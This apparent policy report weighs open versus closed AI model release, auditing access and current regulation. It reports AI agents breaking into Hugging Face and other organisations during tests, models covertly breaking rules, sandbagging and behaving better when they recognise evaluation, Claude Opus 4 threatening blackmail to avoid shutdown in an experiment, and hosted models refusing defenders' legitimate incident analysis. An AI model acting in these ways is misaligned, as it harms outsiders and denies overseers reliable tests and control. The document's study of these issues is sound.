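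Commey then adds the wider benefits of access and the drawback of irreversibility, and compares four policies. The laboratory can keep the model hosted or restricted to approved users, publish it with safeguards, publish it with almost none, or give it to selected defenders first and publish it later. With the baseline numbers, giving defenders a head start ranks first, publishing at once with safeguards is a close second, and permanent restriction is third. Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they deter some opportunists.

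This ranking is also inconclusive because it depends on the inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, publishing with safeguards did best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, restricted access in 18.3%, and publishing with few safeguards in 6.8%. Restricted access did best in only 2.5% of the combinations where opportunistic misuse did the least harm, but in 38.2% of those where it did the most. When Commey widened the range of inputs, restricted access did best in 32.3% of all combinations. These percentages are shares of the cases Commey chose to test, so they don't measure how likely a policy is to be right.

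The exercise does show that a developer who says withholding a model delays attacks should have to explain which groups it delays, by how long, and what defenders will do meanwhile. The developer's own preference for closed or open release is poor evidence of which better protects the public. Commey points out that a company selling hosted access keeps the revenue whether or not the restriction protects anyone, while a company that publishes weights can win users and leave others to bear the harm from misuse. A harmless model lacks the dangerous capability, so *q* is close to zero for all three groups, and withholding the model delays no attack, though it may be good business.

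### How long the delay lasts

The closest measure of these waiting times is the lag between closed models and the open models that match them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index. The gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For hacking, the lag seems somewhat longer. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on company networks, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, though AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September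 2025. By October 2026, Z.ai had a newer model, GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again.

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost half. The best closed models also improved sharply in April 2026, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict when open models will match that improvement.

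By July, Kimi K3 had not caught up with the most capable American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulation had no human defenders and no alarms, so a well-protected company would be much harder to attack. Even so, within days anyone could download a model that had completed an attack only a few closed models had completed before.

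A developer that keeps a new model closed can therefore expect to hold back its most dangerous abilities for several months, perhaps most of a year, before someone releases an open model with the same abilities. The value of this delay depends on how defenders use it. In Commey's baseline, a defender selected for early access takes 4.8 months on average to turn it into working protection. At that rate, 57% of these defenders would be ready within four months and 77% within seven. These figures, like the rest of the baseline, are illustrative, but they show that a few months can make a real difference to software defence. The same delay would help far less against a biological threat that takes years to counter.

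Attackers are also getting better at using the time between a fix and its arrival on people's computers. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Delivering updates faster would have prevented this, but keeping a newer model closed would not have, because GLM-5.3 was already free to download.

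Not everyone can use a published model immediately, which lengthens the delay for some groups. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3. A state agency or a company that rents out access can afford those, but a small hospital can't, nor can most amateur criminals acting alone. More of these groups can run smaller models. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable.

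Keeping models closed delays the spread of their abilities even when open models lag only a short time behind, because the lag would disappear if the leading developers all published their best models on the day of release. But a short lag does weaken the safety argument for keeping an old model closed. Once open models have matched its dangerous abilities, publishing it adds little risk, and the developer needs some other reason to refuse, such as recovering its costs or protecting confidential data.

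### Closed models that harmed outsiders

A closed model can harm people who never used it. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised part of the infrastructure that runs its services. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. Commey, drawing on OpenAI's investigation, attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company used only in-house. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

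Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and it could not have protected itself by declining to buy the model, because OpenAI had not released it. Rules that take effect only when a developer releases a model would not have applied to it.

OpenAI had every form of control that closing a model allows, since it could watch the agents, restrict them and switch them off. But according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them, only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The developer of a published model could not have contained copies on other people's machines, so OpenAI's control had some value, but nobody at OpenAI used it in time to protect Hugging Face.

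On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three breaches by its own models. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model broke into three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. Malicious code from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Like Hugging Face, the organisations had no part in the tests.

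These incidents undermine the idea that a closed model is safe for outsiders because they can't download it. A safety exemption should therefore depend on what a model can do, and the developer should have to establish this before giving the model tools and an internet connection, even if it never plans to sell the model. A model that transcribes dentists' notes would still qualify, because it could not have broken into Hugging Face. The incidents don't support publishing the weights, however. If OpenAI had published its research model, the test could have gone wrong in the same way, and anyone else could have repeated the attack on purpose.

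The attack also showed that safeguards on hosted models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff first asked leading hosted models to help analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack code, which their safeguards treated as an attempt to cause harm. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept the evidence inside the company. The Manhattan Institute cites the episode as a sign of how far the United States has fallen behind China in open-weight models.

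Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated. He says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics within a week.

The incident is good evidence that a defender may need a model that its supplier can't restrict, but it is a single case. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models refused, and nobody has tested how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could have lifted them. Hugging Face is also better able than most organisations to run a large model itself. It recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own machines for work that hosted models reject, and did not ask providers to remove their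 safeguards. Commey suggests that providers could also offer an emergency mode, in which identified responders get fuller help for one case while the provider logs what they do. Either measure would give defenders the help they need during an attack without requiring a developer to publish its most dangerous model.

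## How outsiders could tell that a closed model is safe

A government that gives harmless closed models a safety exemption has to know which models are harmless, but the developer holds most of the evidence. An openness exemption that depended on harmlessness would raise the same problem. Outsiders can take the developer's word, read its published test results, test the model through its normal interface, inspect the weights and training records, or wait to see what happens in use. Each generally reveals more than the one before, though evidence from use can come too late to prevent serious harm.

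### The developer's word and its published results

Any developer can say its model is safe, so the statement alone is weak evidence. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced that his Reflection 70B was the world's best open-source model and beat GPT-4o on every benchmark. Outsiders failed to reproduce the results, and according to IBM, Shumer apologized five days after the announcement, saying "I got ahead of myself." Outsiders could check his claim with standard tests, but they would find it much harder to check a claim that a closed model can't help anyone build a weapon. A law that punished false statements would deter lies but not honest mistakes.

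Published test results are better evidence because they show which dangers the developer looked for, but the developer chooses the tests and decides when to publish. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without any system card (a report on a model's tests and risks). OpenAI's tests also failed to catch an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. A developer is usually believable when it reports a danger in its own model, but if it reports finding none, it may not have looked very hard.

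### Tests through the normal interface

An outsider with hosted access can send prompts to a model and study its answers. Auditors call this black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes it from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning, and from white-box access, which covers the weights, the architecture and all internal activity. Auditors may separately see source code, training data and the developer's own test results. In practice, the developer decides how much auditors see, and often allows only black-box access.

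The safeguards in the version customers use may hide some of a model's abilities, so evaluators need a different version to measure what it can do. OpenAI therefore gave the evaluator METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026).

Auditors can find some harms with black-box access, which lets them query a model but not see inside it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models to make yes-or-no decisions about members of two groups. They then trained a separate network to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between each model's average decisions for the two groups. When this network was reasonably large, raising the number of test questions from 4 to 100 cut its average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Giving it access to the model's internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03.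 A regulator that suspected a bank's lending model of bias could therefore probably do without the model's weights if it could submit enough test applications.

Dangerous abilities are harder to rule out this way. Suppose a tester sends a model 300 requests for help with an attack and it refuses them all. A model that complied with 1% of such requests would refuse all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1%, but a model with a rate just under 1% would still comply with nearly 1,000 of every 100,000 such requests.

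The calculation also applies only to requests like those the tester tried. For instance, a tester who gave up after DeepSeek V4-Pro's first refusal would have thought it safer than AISI found it to be. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative about any setting other than the one tested.

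A test's failure to find an ability in a model is good evidence that the model lacks it only if the test would probably have found the ability had it been there.

### A laboratory trial

For biological weapons, the important question is whether a model helps people do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

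Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their chances.

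The trial by Hong and colleagues does not show that AI gave novices no help. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants finished them that the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and models have improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

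Computer-based tests have produced more alarming results than the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator that relied on computer tests alone might refuse to exempt some models that give little practical help, while one that relied on the laboratory trial might clear a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A regulator could similarly refuse a safety exemption when the evidence is unclear, without banning the model.

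### Models that recognise a test

Tests are also less informative if a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then trained the models to reason about rules against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

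But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be under evaluation. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and its absence made them more common, so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of one set of automated test conversations. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. An outsider with only black-box access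 could not have run that experiment. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result.

Badly designed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which AISI criticised many tests for scheming because they relied on anecdotes and had no control conditions. In one well-known experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had repeatedly tried to produce blackmail, so their result shows that the model could behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

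### Inspecting the weights and training records

An auditor who can see inside a model has a better chance of catching a developer that cheats. Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that answers an auditor's question with the model's response to a different question. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no decisions scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many questions they asked. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers raised the auditor's average to about 0.69, which is still unreliable.

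They also trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. A detector without internal access scored 0.90 after training on 3,000 conversations. A detector that also had access to a single internal layer scored 0.92 after only 100 conversations, and 0.98 after 3,000. But the average score with full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies missing from the training data. For one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the detectors did no better than guessing on two of the models. Internal access therefore makes it much easier to find problems that detectors have been trained on, but may give false reassurance about other problems.

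Training records can show that a model had no opportunity to learn a dangerous skill. A small model trained from scratch on dentists' dictated notes can't have learned to break into computer networks, so an inspector who confirms its size and training data hardly needs to test it for hacking. Such a check is about as close as anyone can get to proving that an ability is absent, and it is easiest for the models most likely to deserve a safety exemption.

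The argument fails for a large model trained on text from across the internet. It also fails for the many specialised products companies build by adapting such a model, because these products may keep much of what the original learned. And it can't rule out harms that require little skill, since even a very small lending model can discriminate.

### Experience in use

Users try things that no tester thought of. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests. A long record of use is good evidence against harms that are common and easy to notice.

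The absence of reported harm is weaker evidence against hidden harms. An applicant rejected by a biased lending model sees only one rejection. The pattern appears only across thousands of applications, and the bank holds those records. A criminal who gets useful help from a model won't report it. Even after someone notices the harm, an outside regulator typically starts with black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to learn more, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026).

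A model's track record is least useful for judging the risk of rare disasters. If a model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, there is a 99% chance that its first year will pass without one, and its record will then look the same as a harmless model's. A good record could therefore justify continuing a safety exemption for a writing assistant, but it is weak evidence of safety for a model that might help design a pathogen.

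### How many dangerous models would pass

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models for a safety exemption and 10 are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It clears one dangerous model and about 941 harmless ones, so about one in 942 cleared models is dangerous. If the test catches only 50% of the dangerous models, five of the roughly 946 cleared models are dangerous, or about one in 189.

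The 90% test also flags nine dangerous models and about 50 harmless ones. Since most flagged models are harmless, a flag should lead to a closer look rather than a ban.

Whether one mistake in 942 is acceptable depends on how much harm it does. Suppose a full safety assessment costs $200,000, and an exemption saves the developer of a harmless model that expense. Clearing about 940 harmless models saves $188 million. If the test misses a share *m* of the dangerous models and each one it clears does an average of *L* in harm that a full assessment would have prevented, the exemption does more good than harm when:

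10 × *m* × *L* < $188 million

| Average harm from each dangerous model cleared (*L*) | Share of dangerous models the test can afford to miss (*m*) |
|---|---|
| $10 million | All of them |
| $100 million | 19% |
| $1 billion | 1.9% |
| $10 billion | 0.19% |

The 90% test is good enough if the average harm is $100 million, but not if it is $1 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe in American state bills. At $10 million, the government could exempt every applicant without testing and the savings would still exceed the expected harm, although the people harmed might reasonably object that the savings went to someone else.

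These numbers are invented, and a real regulator would struggle to replace them. Nobody knows how many applicants would be dangerous. To measure a test's catch rate, testers would need models they already knew were dangerous, perhaps ones they had trained to be. The calculation also treats every dangerous model as equally easy to catch. If the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, the test will tend to miss the ones that could do the most damage.

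### Models that nobody outside has seen

A regulator can assess a closed model only if it knows the model exists. A company that uses a model only in-house doesn't have to tell customers about it, and may give it tools, internet access and weaker safeguards than a commercial model. A regulator that examined only the models whose developers applied for an exemption would have missed the in-house model behind the attack on Hugging Face.

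Outsiders learned only a limited amount even after the attack became public. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

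An outsider may notice that a company has bought a lot of computing power, but can't tell from this what the company has trained or what the model can do. Developers would have to declare their in-house models to the government, at least those large enough to be dangerous, before anyone could judge whether the models deserved a safety exemption. The declaration would not have to be public, and for a hospital's letter-drafting model it could be very short.

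### Who does the testing, and who pays

Government institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart, don't depend on developers for income and can handle classified information about weapons. But they often rely on companies to give them access voluntarily, and a government may have reason to overlook a danger in a model it wants to use.

Private evaluators do much of the other outside testing. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models. Most private evaluators are small nonprofits, and in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for their work. Industry also funds some academic research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative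 on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a partnership with Accenture that included training about 30,000 of the firm's staff to use Claude. Accenture earns money by helping clients use the products that Faculty will examine, though Faculty may still do excellent work.

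OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI may show them source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluator needs. That is far more than a black-box tester sees but less than Altman promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't already approved. A critic told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

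Outsiders also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, employees who fear losing their jobs will tell evaluators less.

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access or payment has a reason to avoid upsetting it. A government could weaken that incentive by charging developers a fee, paying evaluators from those fees and assigning them at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) tested a similar arrangement on pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the old system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions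 as legal. With random assignment, central payment and spot checks, auditors were 80% less likely to do so, and the factories polluted less. The spot checks would be harder to copy for AI, because inspectors can remeasure smoke more easily than they can recheck a judgment about a model.

### Keeping secrets during a test

Developers worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have employees watch embedded evaluators and to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes arrangements that include a secure environment on the company's premises and cooling-off periods. These measures protect the weights, but supervision may discourage frank conversations, and a ban on working for two laboratories at once would reduce the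 already small supply of qualified evaluators.

Agreeing on what evaluators may publish is harder. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October 2026, people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what embedded evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve the full text.

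Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is a reasonable compromise on this point. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. The public still can't examine the removed evidence, so a regulator deciding on an exemption should be able to see the full report in confidence.

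Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A developer that sees the test questions can train its model to answer them safely without making it any safer, and publishing questions about weapons could be dangerous. If an evaluator sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer can record them. The two sides could instead run the test on a secured computer that neither fully controls, and release only the results. Cryptography may eventually help too. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes a way for a developer to prove that it ran an agreed test on a particular model without revealing the weights, though such proofs require a lot of extra computing for large models.

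How much access auditors get should depend on the harm they are checking for. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a developer unwilling to reveal a model's internals could sometimes let auditors ask the model more questions and use more computing power instead. That would work for checking the bank's lending model for bias, but not when the auditor suspects the developer of giving false answers.

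## Existing rules that exempt models by risk or by form of release

Lawmakers usually exempt models from duties to test, disclose or report when the models fall below a threshold for training compute, users, revenue or something similar. They rarely require proof that a model is harmless, which is harder to measure. Some rules also exempt models whose developers have published them. These are all exemptions from safety duties, since none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or China requires developers to publish weights.

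### Washington's voluntary review

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, sets its threshold by hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the government keeps its tests secret. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order's section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

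The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall below it. Because the tests are secret, developers can't train a model to pass them, but they also can't work out for themselves whether their model is exempt.

On August 4, officials showed companies a framework for implementing the order that was narrower than the order itself. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define either condition, and does not restrict open models after their release. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

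A voluntary review works only if developers come forward, which is a practical reason to leave out the Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them. But this reason doesn't explain the exemption for American developers of open models, who could volunteer as easily as OpenAI or Anthropic.

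The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. About a week later, WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to do so. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026), which relays WIRED's story, says open models would join the framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story, gives the standard as the level of Anthropic's Mythos models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and says officials expected the change within months. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether officials had made the change.

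Some officials worried that the exemption would hurt open models. If only closed models could get the government's approval, businesses might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper, and American companies would have less reason to develop them. The same officials accepted that up to 30 days of testing could slow development. An exemption from a voluntary review therefore spares the developer a delay but leaves it without a test result to show a cautious customer, such as a bank.

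Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends a flexible framework by arguing that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. Rapid change justifies revising the rules often, but not hiding them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that the government may have good reasons to classify its tests, but no good reason to hide how the programme works. In Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy is especially damaging for an exemption, because outsiders cannot tell whether officials excused a model for being harmless, for being open or as a favour to its developer.

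The administration has since added a second voluntary scheme. On September 29 six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A developer can avoid these commitments by not signing, however dangerous its models are.

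In October the administration's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The June order neither creates nor forbids such a duty.

### Two bills in Congress

H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, would require the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write disclosure rules for foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, usually with at least a billion parameters. The rules would apply to any organisation that provides "use of or services from" a foundation model that meets one of four tests: risky abilities, more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, or more than 10²⁶ training operations. The ability test also covers models that someone could easily modify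 to do dangerous tasks well, and the user count includes people who use other companies' products built on the model.

The organisation would have to summarise the sources of its training data, describe how it monitors incidents, and report how the model performs in tests, such as on questions about medicine, weapons, loans and hiring. A model with safeguards that stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities would still count as a foundation model, so the bill would still cover it. But the bill requires only disclosure, so a company could report that its model was dangerous and go on selling it.

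The bill's one-sentence openness provision exempts any "fully open-source model" but doesn't define the term. AI2's OLMo models would qualify on any sensible reading. It is less clear whether publishing the weights alone would be enough. The downloads test suggests that it would not, because the test would cover almost nothing if every downloadable model were exempt. The FTC or a court would have to decide.

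The exemption applies to the model, whichever company offers it. A company that served a fully open model to 30 million people would not have to disclose anything about it, but a competitor that served an equally capable closed model to as many people would. The bill also appears not to cover in-house models, because their developers don't provide them to anyone.

H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether open or closed. It lists publishing weights as one example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had sold hosted access to a frontier model and then decided to publish the weights would probably have to issue a new safety report. Under H.R. 8094, the same company could end its duties by publishing the training data and code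 along with the weights.

The FRONTIER Act imposes more duties on larger developers. Any frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a model and tell the Commerce Department about a serious incident within 72 hours. A developer that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year and report regularly on the risks of its in-house use. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending also need continuing assessment by a licensed outside body. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or in-house use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

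The Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based" framework. The bill is aimed at risk, but it sorts developers by their computing, revenue and spending. Any model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train is a frontier model under the bill, even if it is harmless.

The FRONTIER Act disregards the risk from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A model would therefore be excused for repeating a recipe from a library book, but not for repeating one available only from a free chatbot. This part of the bill would help to stop each published model from making the next one's marginal risk look smaller. The clause on weapons is worded less carefully. It covers assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that it excludes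 any help a free model already gives.

As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the bill with Obernolte, a California Republican, released an outline, but not the full text, of a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Neither H.R. 8094 nor H.R. 9925 has become law, and both will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version of the FRONTIER Act seems more likely than a revival of the original.

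### Europe's conditional exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts all but the most capable open models from some duties. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

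The provider of a free and open-source model can skip the documentation for regulators and for other companies. It must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, which is sensible because the weights reveal little about either. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The guidelines exclude models whose licence forbids commercial use or requires companies with very many users to get special permission. Meta's Llama licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so a model can be free to download and still not qualify for the exemption.

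The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The open-source exemption does not cover such a model. Its provider must test it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering, whether it is open or closed. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of its abilities or the number of businesses that use it.

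A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model is harmless. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may submit evidence that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception. The Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. For example, a company that used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a closed model that predicts the weather and writes forecasts in several languages could argue that the model had learned too little about anything else to pose a systemic risk. California's law has no such procedure, but its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, five times the compute used to train this model.

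The AI Act's preamble says that the duties for models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, which are not yet in force, depend on what a system does. They will cover software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a bank with a small lending model could not avoid them by citing the model's low training compute or by publishing its weights.

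### American states and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the FRONTIER Act and has no exemption for open models. All developers above the threshold must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar compute and revenue thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

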